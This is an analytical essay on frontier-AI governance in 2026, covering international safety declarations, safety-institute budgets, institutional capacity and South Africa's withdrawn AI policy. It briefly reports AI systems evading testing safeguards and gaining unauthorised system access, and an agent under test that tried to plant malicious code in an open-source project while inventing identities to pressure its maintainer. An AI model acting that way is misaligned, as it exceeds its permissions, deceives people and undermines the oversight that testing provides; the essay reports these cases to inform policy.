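On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement, which appears on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It cites recent cases in which AI systems evaded testing safeguards and gained access to real systems without authorisation. The leaders make three demands:

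1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

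The statement uses the word "mandatory" in a demand to companies, but the signatories do not promise to pass laws making testing compulsory. As Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out, the statement is not binding, creates no UN agency and specifies no technical threshold. Governments would have to negotiate all of this later.

The first list has 22 signatories, from the European Commission and twenty countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission. The counts probably differ because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

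The statement stayed open to other leaders, and interest in it grew. Stubb and Støre held an online meeting on 28 October that drew leaders from 31 countries, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). Romania's foreign minister took part, although Romania was not on the first list. Attending is a weaker commitment than signing, so 31 is not a new count of signatories. Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reported that experts from interested states would next study how to make AI use safer and discuss possible international mechanisms.

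Eight of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined were on the first list: the EU, Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the UAE. Four of the eight have binding provisions of their own, as do six of the other twelve. Within this sample, governments that signed are therefore no more or less likely to have binding rules than those that did not sign.

A likely reason is that signing takes so little effort. A president can endorse a statement without a parliamentary vote, a budget or technical experts, while a binding law usually takes years and creates opponents. After Singapore's prime minister signed, its digital minister, Josephine Teo, made the related argument in CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* that practical work must support international cooperation. She pointed to the evaluation tools that Singapore's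 AI Safety Institute helps to develop. South Africa endorsed the same text without any relevant document of its own in force.

Some critics think the Call could even delay action. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that the EU and the US government could already act by enforcing existing European legislation and laws against hacking. His objection applies most strongly to the European Commission, which has enforcement powers over model providers. Kenya and South Africa have no comparable law to enforce, and an international institution might give them access to evaluations they could not produce alone.

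### Other statements, other signatories

France and the United Kingdom were missing from the first list, but both were active. Britain was promoting its own plan for global principles through the G20. France followed with a separate initiative on 9 November, published as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

The Paris Call differs from the Nordic statement in that AI companies also signed it. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, ten firms joined, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. They agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, provide early warnings, and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. The governments BetaKit lists are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Global News'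 *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan among the initial endorsers.

This text is also voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to its contents but it would not work without regulators to follow it up. Still, the company signatures give it a practical value that the Nordic statement lacks, because safety institutes depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

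The San Francisco Declaration, a third statement, shows why a declaration's subject matters as much as the number of signatures. South Korea joined it in November, along with the United States, Japan, Australia, Israel, Britain, India, Singapore, Qatar and the UAE. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* describes it as a pact to protect AI technology and its supply chains from hostile actors, and as an effort to counter China. A government can guard its chip industry from theft without taking any position on whether frontier models are safe, even though a tracker of "AI security agreements" might count this declaration alongside the other two.

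The table sets these three statements beside binding provisions for seven governments. For the Call for Control it uses the first list.

| Government | Own binding provisions on general-purpose AI | Call for Control | Paris Call | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | No | Yes |
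| France | No, but EU law applies | No | Yes | No |
| Japan | No | No | Reports differ | Yes |
| South Africa | No | Yes | No | No |

Only South Korea and the United Kingdom have the same pattern. Some of the variation reflects alliances, since the San Francisco Declaration came out of an American initiative, and some reflects who had the chance to take part. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI convention. Five were Latin American, the rest were rich OECD members, and none were African. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee only in 2025, after the text was complete. An African government's absence from that negotiation is therefore weak evidence that it was not interested.

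### National strength and binding law

Stronger countries have larger budgets and more officials, but they do not necessarily do more on every measure of engagement. France scores more than twice as high as Kenya on the composite score that Schwab and colleagues built, yet neither has a binding provision of its own. If anything, the score should favour a link with engagement, because one of its five components, the strength of a country's AI institutions, is itself partly a measure of engagement.

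Economic size, which also contributes to the composite, does no better. The next table lists five countries in descending order of GDP and shows their binding provisions without and with EU law.

| Country, by size of economy | Own binding provisions | Including EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 26 |
| Brazil | 18 | 18 |
| South Korea | 8 | 8 |
| Peru | A few | A few |

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if there is no consistent relation. The correlation between the size of these economies and the number of their own binding provisions is about −0.56, so larger economies tend to have fewer. Counting EU law for France changes the correlation to exactly 0, so the relationship depends on how one country is counted.

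Neither number supports a general conclusion. With five countries, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would pass the usual statistical test, and these five are not a random selection. The example does show that a large, rich country such as Japan can lack binding law, and that a much smaller economy such as Peru can have some.

Which of the two columns to use depends on the question. Counting EU law makes sense for finding out what rules companies face in Paris, and the World Internet Conference researchers counted it for France, Germany and Italy. But crediting France with all 26 provisions is misleading if the aim is to explain what its government has chosen to do, because France was one of 27 member states that helped to shape the AI Act.

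Brazil's total also needs careful interpretation, because its provisions concern courts, elections and criminal conduct. Among these five countries, only South Korea has a domestic law that imposes a binding duty on companies that develop frontier models. Counting only such duties would be more relevant to frontier AI, but it would leave a single case to explain.

### How to test a causal claim

Even a strong correlation would not show whether a government acted for domestic reasons or followed others. Political scientists call the spread of policies between states diffusion. A government may copy a foreign law because it seems to work, because trading partners expect it, or because officials meet the people who wrote it. If several countries adopt similar rules through diffusion, treating each adoption as an independent decision exaggerates the evidence. France and Germany are the extreme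 case, since the same EU regulation applies in both.

Shared wording can show that one law borrowed from another. South Korea's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is the same as California's, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used the figure, so the three probably did not arrive at it independently. But borrowing a number does not explain why South Korea passed a law at all, or why Japan, which had access to the same foreign texts, did not adopt a comparable one. Domestic politics may explain when a country passes a law, even if imitation explains the law's content.

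Timing offers another test. If money is the cause, a government should become more active after its own budget grows, whatever its neighbours do. If imitation is the cause, it should act soon after the countries it usually follows. Researchers can estimate both effects together with event-history analysis, which studies how long each country goes without adopting a policy. A simple version is:

*h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁ × money + b₂ × staff + b₃ × neighbours)*

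Here *h(t)* is the rate at which countries that have not yet adopted the policy do so at time *t*, and *h₀(t)* is the underlying rate, which changes over time for every country. "Neighbours" is the number of comparable countries that have already adopted the policy. Each *b* measures how strongly a factor speeds up or slows down adoption. For example, if *b₃* were 0.69, each additional neighbour would roughly double the rate, because exp(0.69) is about 2.

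The method needs far more cases than are available for binding rules on general-purpose AI. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten adoptions for every factor in the model, though some statisticians accept five. Only ten of the twenty jurisdictions have adopted binding provisions of their own, which is enough to test one factor, or two if five adoptions per factor are sufficient. Testing money, institutional capacity, political attention, expert networks and deliberate restraint together would require 25 to 50 adoptions.

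Larger datasets cover AI policy in general. Schwab and colleagues mention two: the OECD's AI Policy Navigator, which has profiles of 89 states, and the Stanford AI Index, which counts bills passed, but only in G20 states. A regression on either could explain why governments write AI strategies or pass laws that mention AI, but not why some act on frontier risk, because a strategy to train more programmers may have different causes from a duty to test models for weapons risks.

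Reverse causation is another difficulty. A country with many AI safety experts may pass a law because those experts pressed for it, but a law can also increase their number, by giving a regulator money to hire them and companies a reason to seek advice. In France, Kenya and Australia, membership of the network of safety institutes came before a national institute, so a researcher who found both in 2026 could easily conclude that the institute had led to the membership. To avoid this, a study would have to measure staff, spending and expertise as they were before the decision it is meant to explain.

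Many of the likely causes also rise together. Rich countries tend to have bigger budgets, better-staffed ministries, more AI researchers and more press coverage of AI. Any of these factors could explain the income gap that the World Internet Conference researchers found. Adding more rich countries with high ratings and poor countries with low ones would not show which factors matter. The useful cases are countries that don't fit this pattern, such as Switzerland and Israel, which are rich but have no binding provisions of their own.

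With so few cases, a close comparison of similar countries can be more informative than a regression. Japan and South Korea are both high-income allies of the United States in East Asia, with large technology industries and membership in the network of safety institutes. Whatever they share cannot by itself explain why South Korea passed a binding law and Japan relied on guidance. The comparison therefore rules out several simple explanations, including national income, but does not identify the right one, because the two countries still differ in their political systems, their party politics and how much weight companies give to a ministry's advice.

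Events that reach every country at once have a similar limit. The AI incidents of 2026 may help to explain why twenty countries signed a statement that September, but the same news reached the governments that did not sign. To explain the difference, a researcher would need to show that something already present in the signatories made them respond more strongly.

The best evidence of why a single country engages slowly may be a record of what its officials tried to do. If money was the obstacle, there should be a budget request that the finance ministry cut or refused. If staff were short, there may be funded posts that the government could not fill. A bill that had money and expert support but never received parliamentary time would suggest low priority, and a finished draft that a minister held back would suggest deliberate restraint. The same government may face different obstacles to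 different kinds of engagement, since a shortage of specialists can stop it from testing models without stopping its president from signing a declaration.

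## Funding

A shortage of money is the simplest explanation for slow engagement. Testing frontier models requires a great deal of computing power and specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. A government that pays for little of either can expect few results from its safety institute. Budgets are easier to check than most other causes, but newspapers and advocates often compare figures that are in different currencies or cover different periods or activities.

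Governments pay for their own institutes to work on frontier AI risk and give research grants to universities and non-profits, while philanthropists fund outside research and advocacy. These three types of funding can overlap. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, also gives grants. DSIT (2025), the British science and technology department, opened one of the institute's grant programmes to researchers and non-profits worldwide, so British money can fund research in other countries. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports that the programme is worth £5 million, with up to £200,000 for each project.

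General spending on AI is much larger than safety funding. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the British institute's £240 million is part of a £2 billion settlement that also pays for a twentyfold expansion of public research computing. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* reports that UKRI, the national research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI from 2026 to 2030. Some of this computing and research may serve safety, but the totals do not show how much. Counting the whole £2 billion as safety funding would overstate the institute's funding about eightfold.

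### What the institutes receive

On 2 June 2026 David Pocock, an independent Australian senator, asked at a budget hearing why his country's new AI Safety Institute would receive so little compared with its British and Canadian counterparts. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* puts the funding at A$29.9 million over four years for Australia, roughly A$120 million a year (converted from pounds) for Britain, and C$50 million over five years for Canada.

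The British and Australian amounts in the table below come from government documents. The Canadian and Singaporean amounts come from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank.

| Country | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Continuing the institute's current operations |
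| Canada | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | The institute's allocation in the federal budget |
| Australia | A$29.8 million | 2025–26 to 2028–29 | Setting up an institute inside the industry department |
| Singapore | S$50 million | Grant made in 2022 | Setting up the Digital Trust Centre, which became the basis of the institute |
| Japan | "Unclear" in 2024 | – | – |
| France | "Unclear" in 2024 | – | – |
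| South Korea | Not in the 2024 comparison | – | – |

The last three rows do not mean that these governments spend nothing or keep their spending secret. In Japan and France, existing public bodies host the work, so the cost may be included in those bodies' budgets. The Centre for Future Generations left out South Korea because the country had not yet announced its plans in enough detail.

The Australian Government's *Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook 2025–26* gives an official total of A$29.8 million over four years, with A$3.6 million in the first year, then A$10.5 million, A$7.8 million and A$8.0 million. These rounded yearly amounts add up to A$29.9 million, which probably explains why both totals circulate. iTnews' *Gov backs its own AI adoption with $225m* reported almost A$30 million a year, about four times the true yearly average. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government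 has woken up to the risks of AI*, gives A$29.4 million over four years, which does not match the budget papers.

Older comparisons often list Britain's funding as £100 million, its initial investment. In its research plans to 2030, DSIT (2025) allotted the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) then announced another £120 million in October. The Treasury presented this as a lump sum, so it cannot yet be included in a yearly comparison. Spread evenly over four years, it would raise the institute's budget by half, to £90 million a year.

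Singapore's figure is the least certain of the four. The grant predates the institute, and the Centre for Future Generations did not know how much of it remained in 2024. Weatherall puts the institute's budget at around A$11 million a year. That is about S$10 million at the exchange rate in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and the grant would provide the same amount each year if Singapore spread it over five years. The two figures may therefore be for the same money.

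### The budgets per head

The four budgets have to be in one currency and cover one year to be comparable. Weatherall converts Britain's £240 million to A$460 million, or A$115 million a year. Dividing Australia's total by four gives about A$7.5 million a year, and dividing Canada's by five gives C$10 million a year. The table treats a Canadian dollar as equal to an Australian one. A ten percent error in that rate would change Canada's figure per head by only about two cents.

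The populations are rounded to 70 million in the United Kingdom, 41.5 million in Canada, 28 million in Australia and 6.1 million in Singapore. The last column divides each budget by the country's approximate GDP in its own currency (£3.1 trillion, C$3.2 trillion, A$2.9 trillion and S$780 billion).

| Country | Yearly budget | Per head | Per million of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A$115 million | A$1.64 | 19 |
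| Singapore | A$11 million | A$1.80 | 13 |
| Australia | A$7.5 million | A$0.27 | 2.6 |
| Canada | A$10 million | A$0.24 | 3.1 |

Canada's yearly budget is about a third larger than Australia's. Australia spends slightly more per person, while Canada spends about a fifth more relative to GDP. Differences this small depend on the year chosen. In 2026–27 alone, Australia plans to spend A$10.5 million, or 38 cents per person.

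The gaps with Britain and Singapore are too large to result from rounding or the choice of year. Britain spends about six times as much per head as Australia, and Singapore nearly seven times as much. Relative to GDP, Britain spends more than seven times as much as Australia, and Singapore about five times as much. Senator Pocock's comparison with Britain is therefore sound, while his comparison with Canada mostly reflects Canada's larger population.

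### Why total size still matters

Spending per head is a reasonable measure of effort but a poor guide to what an institute can do. Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon takes as much expertise and computing power in Singapore as in Britain. Economists call this a fixed cost because it doesn't rise with the number of people the test protects.

Suppose, for illustration, that a team able to test each new frontier model properly costs A$20 million a year. That is 29 cents per person in Britain, 71 cents in Australia and A$3.28 in Singapore. Britain could pay for the team with about a sixth of its institute's present budget, whereas Australia would have to spend nearly three times what it does now. Singapore spends more per head than any of the others in the table, but its current spending would cover only about half the cost.

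Lack of funding best explains slow engagement in poorer countries. Kenya's economy is roughly a fifteenth the size of Australia's, so an AI governance team with the same budget would be a far heavier burden there, even if ministers considered frontier AI an urgent problem.

Fixed costs matter less when countries can share the results. The personal blog hey.paris points out that the British institute released Inspect, its software for testing models, free of charge in 2024. Inspect includes more than 100 ready-made evaluations, so an Australian team doesn't have to build its own from scratch. The blog argues that Australia should find a niche, such as methods suited to countries that import their AI. Some tests still have to be local, because a British institute has little reason to check how a model handles Indigenous Australian names or Australian regulations.

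According to Weatherall, OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025. Even the British institute's budget of £60 million a year (about US$80 million) is less than half of one percent of that. No middle power can match a developer's own testing programme, so every institute has to choose which risks to examine.

### Money from outside government

Philanthropists have paid for much of the independent research on AI safety and much of the advocacy for regulation. The largest funder has long been Coefficient Giving, which is based in San Francisco and was known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Many of the best-known organisations in the field work in the San Francisco area, Washington, London, Oxford or Cambridge. Britain has therefore probably received more of this money than any other middle power, but the location of well-known organisations is weak evidence of how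 much each country gets.

Published grant lists are incomplete, and they usually identify the recipient but not where the work takes place. Suppose an American foundation gives a grant to a California charity that runs a fellowship in London for researchers from Brazil and India. An analyst could assign the grant to any of four countries. Some charities also pass money on to smaller groups, so adding up all the grants can count the same money twice. Donors who give privately may not appear at all.

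An organisation can also affect national policy without much visible funding. According to the research site Failure First, the think tank Good Ancestors surveyed 139 AI safety professionals in January 2026 about the budget an institute needs. Such a survey costs far less than testing a model, but it can supply figures for a parliamentary debate. Even a complete total of philanthropic spending by country would therefore not measure how much influence the money buys.

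Private support can also come from AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, alongside £100 million from the government. Only part of the lab's work concerns risks from AI itself, but the support is going to a country that already had a large public programme. If other companies and donors make similar choices, private support will widen the funding gaps that public budgets already create between countries.

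The available data do not show whether philanthropic funding makes governments act sooner, because donors may also favor places where politicians are already interested.

### From a budget to influence

The claim that low funding causes slow engagement depends on a chain of steps:

1. A larger budget lets an institute hire more specialists and buy more computing.
2. With more of both, the institute produces tests that companies and other governments find useful.
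3. Useful tests earn it access to unreleased models and influence over how others govern them.
4. Therefore, a government that funds its institute poorly will engage slowly.

Funding helps government AI bodies recruit experts, but pay scales and hiring rules matter too. The Centre for Future Generations calls funding a key input to talent, and within 81 days of its founding, Britain's AI safety institute had hired staff with more than 50 years' combined experience at frontier developers. Its American counterpart had only US$10 million for 2024/25, yet within 74 days it had hired Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, to lead its safety work. The EU's AI Office, with €46.5 million, still had neither a head for its safety unit nor a chief scientist after 104 days. The AI Office also has a law to enforce, so its budget has to cover more work, but the comparison shows that funding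 alone does not fill posts.

New money also may not give an institute more people to test models, because it may go to something other than staff. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, works with the country's AI Safety Institute on alignment research. The Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Proof Committee Hansard* (2026) records that CSIRO will receive an extra A$387.4 million over four years, while its average staffing falls from 5,300 to 5,100. CSIRO told senators that it needed the money partly for ageing buildings, scientific equipment and cyber protection.

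Britain's institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, which gives some support to the second step. But funding and testing are only loosely related. By 2024 Singapore had red-teamed a frontier model, deliberately trying to make it misbehave, on a far smaller budget than Britain's. Once funding passes some minimum, the choice of problem and the quality of the team may matter more than another few million dollars.

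The third step is the most doubtful. Kate Chaney, an independent Australian MP, argues in Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* that the British institute receives 16 times as much funding as Australia's and gets early access to new models as a result. The ratio is about right, since Britain's A$460 million is a little over 15 times Australia's A$29.8 million. The causal claim also has some support. Several AI developers told the Centre for Future Generations that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it was first, though the think tank describes this evidence as anecdotal.

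Britain has other advantages that could explain its access. It is a close American ally, it hosted the first AI safety summit, and Google DeepMind is based in London. The British institute's funding did not protect its access when the US government asked developers to withhold new models from it in autumn 2026.

Legal powers could provide another route to access. In November 2026 Australia announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments. If parliament passes such a law, Australia could gain access that it could not have secured through its budget. The law would reduce the need for a reputation, but the institute would need more money to employ enough specialists to use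 that access.

Even if the first three steps hold, the conclusion applies mainly to technical work. A lack of money could explain why Australia tests fewer models than Britain, but not why its binding rules apply only within particular sectors.

### Budgets as a result of political priority

A small budget may be a sign of low priority rather than the original cause of slow engagement, because ministers fund problems they think are urgent. This objection is hard to answer in rich countries. After hearing what Britain and Canada spent on their institutes, Senator Pocock said that a similar commitment seemed "very doable" for Australia, according to an earlier statement published by Medianet. The government's other spending suggests that he was right. In the same budget update that funded the safety institute, the government allocated A$225 million over four years to help the public service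 adopt AI, more than seven times the institute's allocation.

Australia dropped plans for a permanent AI advisory body that already had funding. Its 2024–25 budget set aside A$21.6 million for the advisory body and the National AI Centre. Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025) reported that the industry department would no longer establish the advisory body. Lack of money cannot explain that decision, although the government may have thought the new institute would do the job better.

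Britain's budget for the institute also changed more quickly than the country's wealth. In October 2025 the government planned to keep the institute at £60 million a year until 2030, slightly less than it was then receiving, even though DSIT's overall research budget was due to grow faster than inflation. A year later, after AI agents had broken into real systems during tests, the Treasury added £120 million. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) notes that the trade association had asked for more money for the institute in its budget submission. The sequence suggests that the government increased funding because events and lobbying had made the institute a higher priority.

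Tim Ayres, the Australian industry minister, defended his institute's funding at the June hearing. He called it a "substantial investment" and said the institute was still recruiting and would get "stronger and better over time". He also said it was set up inside a government department, much like the British and Canadian institutes, and would advise and not regulate. Dudley-Nicholson reports that Ayres had no doubt that the department could give him frank advice.

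His defence is partly fair. The institute was only a few months old, and its funding per head is similar to Canada's. But it resembles Britain's institute in where it sits in government, which is irrelevant to a question about its size. Under the budget at the time, funding would peak at A$10.5 million in 2026–27, fall to A$7.8 million the next year, and settle at A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Any improvement after 2027 would then have to come from experience, free tools or help from partners.

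A government may spend little on AI governance both because it lacks money and because it gives the work low priority. Either way, the head of an institute with a small budget has to decide which models to leave untested. The reason for the small budget matters more for predicting what the government would do if the country became richer. A Kenyan government that wanted to test frontier models might do so once it could afford a team, while an Australian government that already chooses to spend seven times as much on AI adoption might spend the extra money on something else.

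## Institutional capacity

Institutional capacity is the staff, skills, computing resources, access and coordination that let a government test models, write workable rules and make timely decisions. One explanation for slow engagement is that some governments want to act on frontier AI and could pay for it, but lack this capacity.

### What capacity consists of

Testing a frontier model takes specialist staff who can design the tests and interpret the results. They need enough computing power to run the model many times, and access to the model, ideally before its release. Someone then has to get the findings to the relevant ministries and regulators. All of this has to happen quickly, because a developer may replace the model within months.

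An agency needs both expert staff and early access to models to evaluate them before release. Without that access, even a large team of experts can test only models that are already public, and early access is of little use if the staff cannot tell a dangerous result from a harmless one.

Capacity also depends on more than budget. Money pays for computing and salaries, but civil service pay scales can prevent an institute from matching what specialists earn elsewhere, and funding alone does not make ministries share information.

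Capacity differs from authority, which is the legal power to demand information, impose duties or punish. A university laboratory may be able to find a dangerous flaw in a model but cannot order the developer to fix it. A regulator may have the power to inspect every company in an industry but employ only a handful of inspectors. Authority can provide part of an institution's capacity, since a legal right to information gives a regulator some of the access that other bodies have to negotiate.

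The claim that weak institutional capacity slows engagement becomes circular if researchers measure capacity by whether a country has an AI safety institute, because founding one is a form of engagement.

### The split between testing and enforcement

Schwab and colleagues identified 144 public bodies named in the rules they examined. Governments created only 31 specifically for AI. Another 84 are older bodies that later received a formal AI mandate, and the remaining 29 deal with AI through their existing functions. By type, the largest groups are ministries and departments (53) and sectoral regulators (33).

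Only four of the 31 AI bodies have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and Kenya's Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner, which exists only in a bill. Across all 144 bodies, 48 percent have such powers, which means that about 65 of the 113 older bodies (58 percent) have them, compared with 13 percent of the new AI bodies. The Emirati bodies may have little to enforce on general-purpose AI, because the study found no binding federal rules on it in the UAE.

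Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's has the legal power to act on its findings. If the British institute found that a new model gave real help to someone building a weapon, it could tell the developer, brief ministers and publish a warning, but it would have no statutory power to make the company delay the release. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine online platforms, but the Online Safety Act, which it enforces, places no duty on providers of general-purpose models.

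Information often fails to reach the bodies with the power to act on it. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on systemic risk assessment require anyone to share the results with a named authority. No rule in the sample makes an evaluation institute responsible for detecting breaches of an AI prohibition, and no body has the job of combining incident reports from different developers and sectors. If the same model failed in a hospital, a bank and a court, three authorities might each see an isolated problem.

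The count shows powers on paper only, and it leaves out any body that the rules do not name, however active it is.

Governments deliberately designed the early AI safety institutes without regulatory powers. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a study by the American think tank IAPS, found that the British, American and Japanese institutes all lacked such powers. Supporters of this design argue that developers will share more with testers who cannot fine them. The Centre for Future Generations also argues that, while the technology is changing fast, a government can use an institute to learn about it before regulating it.

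Wählisch (2026) argues in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that an institute that relies on cooperation may lose access to a company's next model if it criticises the company too forcefully. The company can also mention government testing in its own reports without disclosing what the testers found or how it responded.

Trust and enforcement both matter, and a government could pursue both by keeping the testers separate from the regulator but requiring them to report serious dangers to it. Australia's planned AI regulator, with its penalties for refusing an assessment, would work roughly like this. Developers might then be more guarded with the testers, but they would find it harder to turn them away.

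The argument for learning first also depends on the government regulating later. Schwab and colleagues found that Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore, Nigeria and the EU tended to build or plan evaluation capacity before creating duties for developers. Of these, only the EU has so far added a binding duty to evaluate models. Schwab and colleagues cite earlier research that found that its AI Office lacked the resources for such a large mandate.

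### Three ways to build an institute

Britain built a new team and recruited heavily from outside government. The government announced a taskforce on frontier models on 24 April 2023 and named its leader on 18 June, according to the Centre for Future Generations. The AI Safety Institute, which ministers announced that November, was the same taskforce under a new name, and it had already published its first progress report.

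The British team described itself as a start-up within government, and its organisers drew on lessons from the Covid pandemic about staffing a public body quickly. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, joined the advisory board, and the academics Yarin Gal and David Krueger became research leads. Personal and professional ties helped this kind of recruitment. The Centre for Future Generations also credits the strong support of Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, for the institute's speed, so flexible hiring was not the only cause.

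The institute differed from an ordinary government unit in how it hired and how much backing it had, so a government that copies only the institute's place inside a department should not expect the same results.

The institute's published work includes the Inspect testing software, a description of its approach to evaluations, and research on safeguards and dangerous capabilities. It has also published an account of its own mistakes. In the most serious incident it disclosed in July 2026, an AI agent under test tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. Wählisch notes that the institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. Even a well-staffed institute can therefore lack safe procedures, and a newer one would need them before running similar tests.

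In 2024, Singapore expanded an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre, into its AI safety institute. The centre had opened in June 2022 and worked on testing, safe design and ways to trace the origin of digital content. Singapore's public bodies have since published much practical material for companies to use voluntarily, including the AI Verify testing framework, which lists specific technical attacks to test for, and a 2026 starter kit for testing applications built on language models.

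Canada and Australia set up units inside government departments. Canada launched its institute in November 2024 and divided the work. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that one body runs academic research programmes while another does government-directed research. More than a year after the launch, the National Research Council had only recently advertised for staff to evaluate frontier models. In its 2026 AI strategy, the government promised to expand the institute, which it has since renamed the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute.

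Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025. Britain's institute had a head start of more than two years, so it is too early to compare their published work fairly.

### Whether an existing body slows things down

The Centre for Future Generations observed in 2024 that institutes built from scratch seemed to produce results sooner. An older organisation has its own priorities, managers and hiring rules, and its staff may treat frontier AI as an addition to their main job. The EU's AI Office fits this explanation because it grew out of earlier European work on AI regulation and was slow to fill its senior technical posts.

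Singapore tested a frontier model early. One difference between Singapore's centre and the EU AI Office is that the centre was already doing technical work close to its new task, while the Office had to build a testing team and prepare to enforce a large new law at the same time. How closely an institution's earlier work matches its new task may therefore matter more than how long the institution has existed.

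This conclusion is tentative because the comparison covered only six institutions in their first months, and Singapore differs from the EU in many other ways, including having to satisfy one government instead of 27. Still, Singapore's example is enough to show that a government can move quickly without starting from scratch.

### Using the regulators a country already has

A country without an AI regulator can give some of the work to existing authorities. Financial supervision is the best-developed example. Schwab and colleagues found five documents on general-purpose AI for financial firms, from Britain, India, Israel, South Korea and the UAE. None is a statute, but 15 of their 21 provisions come from bodies with their own enforcement powers. Those 15 make up more than a quarter of all provisions from such bodies in the dataset.

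The guidance carries weight because the supervisor is in regular contact with the banks it licenses, so a bank can expect questions about the guidance at the next meeting. India's document is a report by an advisory committee, not an instruction from the supervisor, so none of its provisions has the same force.

Supervisors can also have some indirect influence on AI companies. The UAE central bank's guidance calls for qualified outsiders to review the cybersecurity of a bank's AI suppliers every year. A supplier that wants banks as customers has a reason to cooperate, even if it is based abroad and holds no licence that the supervisor could revoke.

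Sectoral rules have only a narrow influence on model developers. A bank can ask whether a supplier protects customer data, but it has little reason to ask whether the supplier's model could help someone make a pathogen, and a developer could refuse to answer without losing much business. Of the 97 provisions in the sectoral rules studied, 25 apply to model providers. Only four call for an evaluation of the model itself, and none of them is enforceable.

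Older reporting rules can also miss AI failures, but regulators can partly fix this by changing what triggers a report. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises suspicion. India's cybersecurity agency has added AI-assisted hacking to the events that organisations must report within six hours. Officials in both countries could use an existing reporting system, which avoided the delay of building a new one.

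A government can require its own departments to assess AI risks. In New South Wales, a circular requires state agencies to use an assessment framework that covers whether an AI system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation. These criteria are close to the central concerns of frontier safety, but they apply only to systems the state government uses.

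Existing regulators are a good substitute for a dedicated AI regulator when the danger arises from how an organisation they supervise uses AI, but not when a model poses the danger wherever people use it. A country that lacks the capacity to build an AI regulator can still make progress on the first kind of danger, so the lack of one does not by itself explain why a government has done nothing.

### South Africa's withdrawn policy

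South Africa's draft national AI policy failed because of a basic error in preparation. The cabinet approved it in late March 2026, and the government published it on 10 April for two months of public comment. Two weeks later, the news site News24 reported that the draft's reference list cited academic journals that did not exist.

Solly Malatsi, South Africa's communications minister, withdrew the country's draft AI policy on 26 April. He said the most plausible explanation for its fake sources was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them, according to CNA's *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*. SAnews, the government's news agency, quoted him as saying that the failure had damaged the credibility of the whole document (*Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026).

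Malatsi later told parliament that his department had a "systems" problem and a "people" problem. According to ITWeb's *MPs question minister's handling of revised AI policy*, the department had no internal process for detecting undisclosed AI text, so nobody caught the false references. The department suspended two officials while it investigated. Some members of parliament worried that they were scapegoats for a wider lack of oversight, which would mean the failure was more about management than individual skill.

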